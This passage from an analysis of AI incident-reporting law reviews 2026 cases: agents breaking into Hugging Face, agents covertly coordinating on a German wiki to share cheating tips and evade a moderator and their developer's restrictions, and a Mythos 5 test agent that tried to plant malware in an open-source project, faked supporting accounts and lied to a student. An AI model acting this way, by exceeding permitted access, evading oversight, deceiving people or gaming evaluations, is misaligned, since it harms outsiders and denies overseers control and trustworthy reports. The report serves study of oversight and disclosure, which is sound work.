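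OpenAI's other choices suggest that it reads the duty narrowly. It filed no formal report about its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, or about their use of a German-language website as a message board. Outside researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw at RubyGems. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. The dispute may not affect whether OpenAI had to report, since an attempted attack that causes no serious harm falls outside the definition.

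This supports the conclusion of Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but future incidents may not be. Apart from the level of harm, one reason is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Of the two models behind the intrusion, only GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply.

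That argument has merit but is not conclusive. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The exemption is also easier to defend for activity that stays inside a laboratory than for a break-in at another company. Still, a reporting duty should not depend on which of two models was involved in the attack, as it might at present.

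The AI Office may have to settle whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about this summer's incidents, after judging the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews' reporting. The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The office gained the power to enforce the rules only in August, after the intrusion.

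### What EU law requires of deployers

The Act also has duties for deployers, but only those that use high-risk systems. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. Article 73 gives the provider the main duty to report to the authorities. The provider's deadline runs from when it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may file an incomplete report first (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

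These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On either timetable they did not apply in July. They would not have covered the intrusion anyway, because Hugging Face was the target of OpenAI's agents rather than a user of them, and the Act gives a target no role in reporting.

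They would fit the invented hospital much better. If its assistant counted as a high-risk system and a cancelled scan had seriously harmed a patient, the hospital would have had to tell the provider at once. This is the only duty in these laws that requires a user of a model to warn a company that might be able to fix it.

Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion, may have had the most familiar reporting duties. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, and EU data protection law requires companies to notify a regulator if a breach involves personal data. Whether either rule applied depends on what the agents took from Hugging Face. It is odd that a company may have to report losing people's data to an AI agent when the company whose agent took the data may not have to report it.

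### Washington: promises

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and nothing in federal law required OpenAI to give the authorities a safety report. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Criminal law covers some of the conduct, since breaking into another company's computers can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that act does not require anyone to report a break-in. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that had carried out the same intrusion would probably have faced an indictment or sanctions. Members of Congress have since demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

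The federal government's response has so far relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) A federal task force has demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and is designing a process for it. In October, the agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published practices for companies to follow. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

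A company may well keep such a promise, especially with the White House watching, but the accord itself creates no penalty comparable to those in the state laws if the company breaks it. The task force's demand for immediate disclosure is stricter than any statutory deadline but has the weakest enforcement.

### Employees who speak up

Someone inside OpenAI could have reported concerns in May or June without waiting for the company, and SB 53 protects some of the people in that position. A developer may not prevent or punish such reports by a "covered employee", meaning one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency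 rules.

Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the reporter every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But it covers only disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. So if an OpenAI engineer had seen the list of 14 stolen credentials on 10 July and telephoned Hugging Face, the threatened company, this part of the law would not have protected the call. It might not have protected a complaint to the engineer's own manager either, unless the engineer could reasonably connect some misbehaving agents with a danger to more than 50 lives or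 a billion dollars of property. Employees outside the covered group keep California's general right to report violations of the law, but that right helps little if the silence they are worried about is legal.

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not name contractors or evaluators. The METR staff who went into OpenAI were not its employees, so they could not count on the protection its employees had. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act.

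New York's RAISE Act has no section on employees, though the state's general whistleblower law still applies. In September the state's attorney general invited AI workers and others to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Evaluators can use the portal too, but anonymity protects them less if they belong to a team of three that everyone knows had access.

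### Whether to widen the duties

Many of the people involved now want broader rules. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion, though he is running for Congress and has an interest in saying so. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

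The most specific proposals come from GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026. It has seven recommendations:

1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.
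5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbour arrangements that reward early, candid reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Requiring reports of near misses would have made the biggest difference to the timing, because the events of May could have become reportable before anyone outside was harmed. Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face most. If it could have traced the agents to their operator on 13 July, it could have called OpenAI a week before OpenAI worked out what had happened. The recommendation on data also applies here, since OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the server in early July. Covering internal use would add less in California than one might expect, because SB 53 already covers it and most events fall below the level of harm at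 which the law requires a report.

GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves, a list that doesn't include mandatory reports. State reports are confidential, so officials may know more than the public does, but outsiders can't tell how often models escape. In July, KQED could find only two frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has since done so too. The other developers may have prevented failures through good security, missed them through poor monitoring, or chosen not to disclose them.

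Cost is probably the weakest of the serious objections to a wider duty. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, which is a good reason to exempt them. But OpenAI can afford to file the basic report under SB 53, which consists of a date, a short description and answers to two questions. Investigations cost more, though the METR and Redwood team needed only a few days on site for a narrow one.

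A more serious problem is the number of reports. Tests such as ExploitGym produce attacks by design. If every attack counted as a near miss, Cal OES would receive a great many reports that it has no means of judging, and the important one could go unread, much as Hugging Face's own security alerts did. A narrower rule could avoid most of this, for example by requiring developers to report whenever a model reaches systems outside their control without permission. That rule would have covered the unauthorised internet access in May but not the thousands of ordinary attacks inside the test. It would miss dangerous behaviour within the developer's own systems, such as the takeover of OpenAI's server.

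The hardest objection to answer is that reports can leak. SB 53 includes a finding that incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A report filed on 5 July might have described a flaw in Artifactory before JFrog had released a fix, which would have given attackers a reason to steal it from the agency. Keeping the report secret reduces that danger but also keeps it from the next victim. Coordinated disclosure, which OpenAI used with JFrog, partly solves this problem for software companies. No state statute makes the agency that receives an AI incident report responsible for working out who is exposed and telling them in time.

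### Who must report, and who may

The table does not cover data protection law or contracts between the parties. "May" means that a reporting channel exists or that these laws do not forbid the report, although a contract still can.

| Party | Must report | May report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | California: critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people. New York, from 1 January 2027: the same events within 72 or 24 hours. Illinois: similar, with many duties starting in 2028. EU: serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, without undue delay | Near misses and lesser incidents, to the same agencies; a warning to the victim, customers or other developers |
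| Cloud host | Nothing about another company's model | To the developer, the affected customer or California's portal; New York's portal from January 2027 |
| Deployer | EU, once the high-risk rules apply: serious incidents involving a high-risk system, first to the provider and then to the authorities. US states: nothing | To the developer, the host or the state portals |
| Evaluator | Nothing | To the developer, the state portals or the New York attorney general; to the public where its contract allows |
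| Outside researcher | Nothing | To the developer, the affected company, the state portals or the public |

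## The German wiki: outside researchers found what the developer had not disclosed

On 4 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, four outside researchers revealed that another group of the company's agents had spent weeks posting messages on a German website called DseWiki. OpenAI already knew about the posts but had not told the public.

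DseWiki is a site for programmers that anyone can edit. It is about 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Between May and July, the agents made at least 15,000 posts, and some counts go as high as 18,000.

According to the researchers' reconstruction, OpenAI had given these agents timed research questions, not a hacking test, and meant them to read web pages but not write on them. The agents found that they could edit some old wikis anyway. They used DseWiki to share answers and advice on cheating, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding notice.

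### A moderator with nobody to tell

The agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May, according to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). On 2 June a human moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleaned it up. The agents came back on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June one of them worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents began saving copies under names starting with "ZZZ". The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

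The moderator saw the agents' activity more than five weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion but could only delete pages. About half the agents had chosen names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name, and a volunteer clearing spam had little reason to treat it as evidence of a failure inside an AI company. The server logs were not much more help. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies, and Microsoft would have had to identify the customer behind the addresses.

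Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, came across the wiki in late August with fellow researchers Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. After the Hugging Face intrusion, they had started looking for stray agents on the open internet and asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of site such agents might be able to write on. Its suggestions included early wikis. The researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild the pages that the moderator had deleted. The usernames, the Azure addresses and repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees all pointed to OpenAI. No single clue would have been enough, but together they made a strong case, and OpenAI confirmed the link the day after publication.

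The researchers took their report to Reuters, which published the story as an exclusive.

### When OpenAI knew

In its confirmation, OpenAI did not say when it learned of the posts. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). The researchers put the date earlier. They found visits from OpenAI's network addresses on 21 and 22 June, just before the posts stopped, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI knew before the July intrusion (*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, 2026).

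The visits are good evidence that someone at OpenAI knew in June, but weaker evidence that its leaders did. In May, one OpenAI team had seen agents misusing the Artifactory server, but the leaders of the July response had not heard about it. A team could likewise have shut down the agents in June without senior officials learning of it until August.

Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress had already written to OpenAI on 10 August, asking, among other things, how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or testing. OpenAI replied on 31 August and referred in a footnote to "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Casar (2026) complained two days later, before the wiki story broke, that OpenAI had declined to describe or count these activities.

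Mowshowitz calls the omission a cover-up. The footnote may have referred only to the Artifactory activity, which OpenAI had already described, and the wiki agents had permission to read the internet. But Casar had also asked how often models in internal use had acted outside their authorised boundaries, and a complete answer to that question would probably have included the thousands of forbidden posts.

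Whether OpenAI's lawyers discouraged an investigation is also in dispute. Four people told Reuters that investigators who wanted to look more widely at the agents' behaviour had met resistance from others at the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI replied that claims that its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident" were false. Willison calls this a narrow denial. It doesn't cover resistance from anyone outside the legal team, and an investigation of "the incident" may not be the wider one the sources described. In Fortune, Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reported that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet, which Reuters' article does not report.

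Willison doubts that OpenAI had a motive to cover this up, since the evidence was on public websites. That is a fair point, but for two months nobody outside OpenAI connected the posts to the company.

### An incident or ordinary misalignment

OpenAI explained its silence in a statement of 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. The company said it had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and disclosed it quickly, but had considered the wiki a case of misalignment (model behaviour the developer did not intend), "similar to the ones we'd shared" in earlier publications. It added that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework.

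The distinction has some merit. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from DseWiki, and Reuters later described the behaviour as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. But Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the site an attempted hack, which OpenAI disputed. The wiki's operator also spent hours cleaning up.

OpenAI's comparison with its earlier disclosures is less convincing. ExploitGym's tasks required agents to attack software, so one could partly blame the test for the Hugging Face intrusion. Anyone trying to understand that July intrusion would have wanted to know that the wiki agents broke their restrictions and cooperated to avoid a moderator even though they had been answering questions about public statistics.

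Whether the posts were an "incident" depends again on the definition. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Thousands of agents evading their developer's controls would probably qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines, but says that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories cleanly. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events either.

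On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived in June, OpenAI told a regulator months before it told the public, but if it arrived after 4 September, the press probably prompted it. The Commission's statement seems to conflict with Euractiv's account that OpenAI filed no formal report about the wiki. Perhaps OpenAI sent information without treating the matter as a "serious incident" under Article 55, but neither side has explained the difference.

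OpenAI didn't need a standard to publish a short account in June, so the lack of one, though a problem, doesn't explain the silence.

### Publishing before telling OpenAI

OpenAI complained that it could not respond meaningfully to the report because Reuters and the researchers had refused its request for a copy. But it seems to have had at least some of the evidence, since it disputed Olejnik's view the day before publication, after analysing the material.

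The usual argument for coordinated disclosure is that publicizing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. OpenAI prefers to report flaws it finds in other companies' products through private channels, such as a vendor's security email address, and by default avoids posting on public trackers.

That reasoning applies only weakly to DseWiki. The agents had stopped posting there by early July, so the researchers didn't need to hold back their report until OpenAI had stopped the agents. Advance notice could still have let OpenAI correct mistakes and check its records for other sites. But OpenAI could also have released its own version first or pressed for a delay. The researchers believed that it had known about the wiki since June and said nothing, so they had good reason not to let it control the timing.

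The owners of other old wikis had a better claim to advance notice than OpenAI did. The report showed how an agent could write on such sites, and imitators could have used that information before the owners secured their sites. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides hosting and software for DseWiki and five other affected wikis, so warning him could have protected several at once. The researchers could have warned hosts like him a few days before publication and given OpenAI the text at the same time, without letting OpenAI change the publication date.

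Von Arx doubts the Hugging Face hack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. This is probably too strong, because the intruders relied on exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems that the wiki posts would not have revealed. But the OpenAI leaders who restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July did not understand why a message board mattered, and a public account of the wiki activity in late June might have taught them.

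### More sites

The researchers published their data, and others were using it within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, had soon found at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

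Reuters then compared the work of six sets of investigators. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman explain that many of them searched for text identical to the posts on DseWiki, similar usernames, or work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Their totals differed, but everyone Reuters spoke to had found more than ten sites. Von Arx's group counted credible signs of agent activity on 23 further sites. Reuters could not verify every claim.

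Many of the sites belonged to people with no security staff. One was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up for a high school class in 2008, and two were the personal sites of Polish tech workers. Agents had also used link shorteners at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents took access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to collect public crime statistics from an FBI service. One key, whose owner had no connection with the wikis, ended up in a Vanderbilt log that anyone could read.

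On 9 September Leitner said that OpenAI had still not contacted him. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners. On the same day Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked the company for a full list of the sites and the date it had learned of them.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records without waiting for a notice. On 5 October it announced that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had made unapproved edits and tried unsuccessfully to break into a note-taking tool. Their heavy traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) recounts that the foundation found no evidence of a compromise but complained of the effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity. A school wiki could hardly have carried out such an investigation. By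 the time of the foundation's announcement, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records and had notified the owners of six Australian government sites.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its promised rules on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They are voluntary. Any employee who suspects a case of misalignment can refer it to the safety and alignment teams, and the reports go to the public. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, set out the three tracks:

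| Track | When OpenAI will report publicly |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later, with no fixed deadline |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but legal, security or disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if others overrule them. OpenAI says it will lean towards transparency when it is unsure how significant a case is, which should help with cases such as the wiki.

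Suppose the framework had existed in June, an employee had reported DseWiki on the 22nd, and the count had started that day. OpenAI would have published a report by 30 June under the first track, well before the Hugging Face intrusion, or by about 9 July under the second, probably too late to help. But DseWiki belonged to a third party, so OpenAI could have put the case on the track with no deadline. OpenAI may therefore take longest to disclose the events that most concern outsiders. A public report is also a poor way to reach a site's owner, who may never look at OpenAI's website.

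OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one case, models in separate training runs had used Artifactory to exchange answers. In others, models had concealed mistakes, looked for leaked access keys or uploaded files to public sites without asking. Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October 2025, so nearly a year could pass before the public heard of a case. On 9 September, a week before it published the framework, OpenAI had urged Congress to go beyond voluntary disclosure and require written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

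### The entries in the OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor that groups news articles about AI incidents and adds machine-written summaries. It has at least three entries on DseWiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the event to "spring 2024". *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* puts its start in May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' first article referred to "this spring" and "May" without giving a year, which may be why the software got the dates wrong.

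The monitor makes the coverage easier to find, and each entry includes reasons for its classification. The "spring 2024" entry classes the event as an incident because the agents' control of the site harmed property and disrupted a community. That is a clearer answer than OpenAI gave. But the entry lists the type of harm as "reputational" and those affected as the "general public", which leaves out the moderator and the site's owner. A researcher who used the entries to count incidents by year could count DseWiki twice, both times in the wrong year.

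Better editing would fix the dates, but a database built on published accounts will still miss unpublished incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limit. Of its 26 cases, 24 come from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to release, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

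## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests: the evaluator found a danger it had helped to cause

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests had been attacking strangers on the internet. AISI, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models. It had connected these models, which others had made, to the internet and switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It told the public a week later. By then a student in Texas had caught the worst of the attacks, without knowing that the attacker was an AI.

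### The tests

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to break in and find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts in all. The agents had open internet access so they could fetch the tools a human attacker would use, and AISI turned off the developers' filters. Both practices were common among evaluators.

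In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that AISI had not authorised. Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion, took the other 2. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates are a poor basis for ranking the two models. AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out, and one Mythos 5 agent took a large share of the 19 actions.

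That agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a small open-source program, which anyone can propose changes to. It had wrongly concluded that the program's maintainer, the developer who approves changes, was connected with the exercise. It proposed an update containing hidden malware, invented people to vouch for the update, and sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, neither of whom had any connection to AISI. If the maintainer had accepted the update, it could have infected the computers of anyone who later installed the program. AISI has found no evidence that the attempt harmed anyone.

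AISI's mistakes contributed. In some runs, staff gave agents working on the new, harder range the instructions for the older one, which made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

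Later experiments suggest that a better prompt might not have prevented the attack, contrary to what Schneier's view implies. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation for AISI and edited the summary Mythos 5 kept of its own work. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, the model still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. When asked directly, it usually answered that such an attack would harm a real person. Clear instructions therefore made a large difference, but AISI had found a fault in the model as well as in its own test.

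AISI also had some reason to expect trouble. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission, it published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The unsanctioned actions began four days later. Cheating on a test is very different from attacking strangers, and AISI had little time to redesign its testing programme, but it had enough time to pause testing. AISI has since admitted that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

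### The student's warning

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found hidden malware in the agent's update and posted a warning on the project's page. He was spending the last week of July looking for software projects to help with, so that he could build up his portfolio on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers share code. He told Reuters (2026) that more than 20 employers had turned him down for internships.

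The agent denied it, then used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to claim that she had reviewed the code and found it clean. Demir began to wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion. He stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the update.

Demir's warning probably came before AISI noticed anything. The agent argued with him through two accounts and replaced its code more than once, which would be a lot to do in the hour between AISI's alert and the end of the runs.

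Demir could tell from the code that the update was malicious, but not who had written it. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. Claude could help him confirm that the code was malicious, but not that another Claude model had written it. He could protect the project without knowing this, because he needed to know only that the update was dangerous. But it mattered for everyone else the agents might approach, because he could not have told AISI to stop its test or Anthropic to look at its model when he had no reason to think that either was involved.

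Checking the code also put him at some risk. Willison describes a diagram in AISI's technical report which shows that the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of a suspicious user, apparently Demir. If he had run the code directly on his own computer, he might have been the first person it harmed.

GitHub had also seen part of the problem. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, it suspended an agent's account over malicious material, and the agent appealed. Suspending an account does little against agents that can open new ones and share them with one another, as these did.

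### From the alert to publication

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious update. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also suspended its staff's access to GPT-5.6 Sol and three Anthropic models. By contrast, OpenAI's on-call staff had let their run continue after the alert of 27 June.

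AISI responded quickly to the alert, but by then agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring that was not built to watch tests in progress. The agent triggered it by hiding its traffic. An agent that attacked people over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed until somebody read the transcripts.

Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users the agent had dealt with. AISI also contacted the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its public post gives no exact dates for these notices but describes them as already made, which means they were sent between 28 July and 4 August. According to a reader who summarised the technical report in a comment on Schneier's blog, AISI also notified Britain's National Cyber Security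 Centre (NCSC) and CAISI, the US government's AI testing body.

Telling GitHub before the public was sensible because GitHub could remove the malicious material before publication drew attention to it, and could reach users whom AISI might know only by an account name. AISI also didn't name Demir or the project, which let him decide whether to talk to a reporter.

### Who owned the warning

The maintainer could reject one update, GitHub could close accounts and warn its users, and AISI could stop the agents, but only Anthropic and OpenAI could change the models. None of the AI laws described earlier required AISI, as an evaluator, to report anything.

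AISI nevertheless took responsibility for the emergency. It was well placed to do so because, unlike Hugging Face two weeks earlier, it knew whose agents they were and could stop them all at once. The operator of an agent, whether a company or a government institute, therefore seems the right party to be responsible for the first warning.

Responsibility for the fault in the model is harder to assign. AISI could describe the fault to Anthropic but could not order a remedy, and *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Anthropic therefore decided for itself what to do and when. On 9 September, it wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it planned to examine AISI's transcripts. It published the results on 23 October, 87 days after the alert.

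That delay was less dangerous than it sounds, at least for ordinary customers, because neither model was on sale in the form AISI had tested. The filters missing from the tested versions would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. Anthropic also depended on AISI for the evidence. The transcripts contained sensitive information, so the two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read them in full and a larger group would see redacted versions.

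OpenAI needed the warning nearly as much as Anthropic did. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their experiment on seven models, and six of them, from both companies, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. AISI then built a simulated test with 100 scenarios, which it can run on any new model. It reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how the model moved step by step further outside its task. If AISI had treated the July tests as a private matter between itself and Anthropic, OpenAI might have learned about Astra's behaviour much later.

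### The ordinary route

AISI more often looks for weaknesses in a model's safeguards, which it normally reports privately to the developer under a voluntary arrangement. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and with the NCSC it examined how far the software industry's methods of disclosing flaws could be adapted to AI safeguards. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for bypassing the safeguards of the best-defended systems. The usual argument for telling developers first is strong for a finding of that kind.

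The developer whose safeguard failed is clearly responsible for fixing a flaw of this kind. The developer can adjust the safeguard, the evaluator can repeat the attack, and both can report how long the repair took.

Little of that applied in July. Strangers needed to hear about the attack at once, and little was left to keep secret after AISI had stopped the agents and GitHub had cleaned up. There was also no quick repair to wait for. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in the recreated situation, but Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement may partly reflect the model's suspicion that this was a test. If so, the result is weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere, and nobody can yet say when the problem will be fixed.

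### Describing one's own failure

As a government body, AISI was able to publish within a week and name both developers' models, which a private evaluator's contract might not have allowed. It disclosed the mistaken instructions, the open internet access and the lack of live monitoring, and much of the criticism of AISI rests on facts it chose to reveal. It also printed the exact prompt, which Schneier notes OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their own incidents.

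But AISI also had an interest in how the incident was presented. It relies on developers' goodwill for access to models with the filters off, and it needs the public to trust it with those models. It wrote that it had identified the behaviour "through our own procedures" and that this was precisely the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. Both statements are fair up to a point, though the procedure was a general alarm that went off on the third or fourth day. AISI also said the incident happened in a "controlled evaluation", an odd description of a test that sent malicious emails to real people.

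The emphasis in AISI's public post obscured Demir's part. Its opening summary credits "a human maintainer" with catching the code. Further down, the post mentions a public challenge and a suspicious member of the public who opened the code safely, but it doesn't say that this person had warned the maintainer. Scientific American therefore reported that the maintainer had rejected the code. The technical report includes Demir's warning, under the label "PERSON_C", but most people learned of it from Reuters on 20 August. AISI could have protected his identity and still said plainly that the warning came from an outsider.

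AISI had promised an independent review by METR. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that outside researchers should lead or review the investigation of any serious incident. On 4 August, AISI and METR were still discussing the review's scope. By 23 October, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, but there was no result to report. The two analyses published that day came from AISI, which ran the agent, and Anthropic, which made the model. Both were about why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

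AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, separately addressed AISI's own part in the incident. It announced tighter internet controls, live monitoring and changes to test design. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and could now resume most of its work. The changes address the causes AISI had identified, but they don't explain why it left internet access open after 21 July. To find out, METR would need AISI's internal records and interviews with the people who made the decision, because the agents' transcripts won't show the reason.

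## METR inside OpenAI and Anthropic: what an evaluator is allowed to say

AISI could publish within a week partly because the test was its own. METR, a nonprofit, needs a company's permission to see its records, and that permission comes with terms on what METR may examine and what it may say afterwards. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators into their offices under three arrangements. All three let evaluators publish something, but they are much less clear about whether evaluators may warn anyone before publishing.

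### Six days at OpenAI

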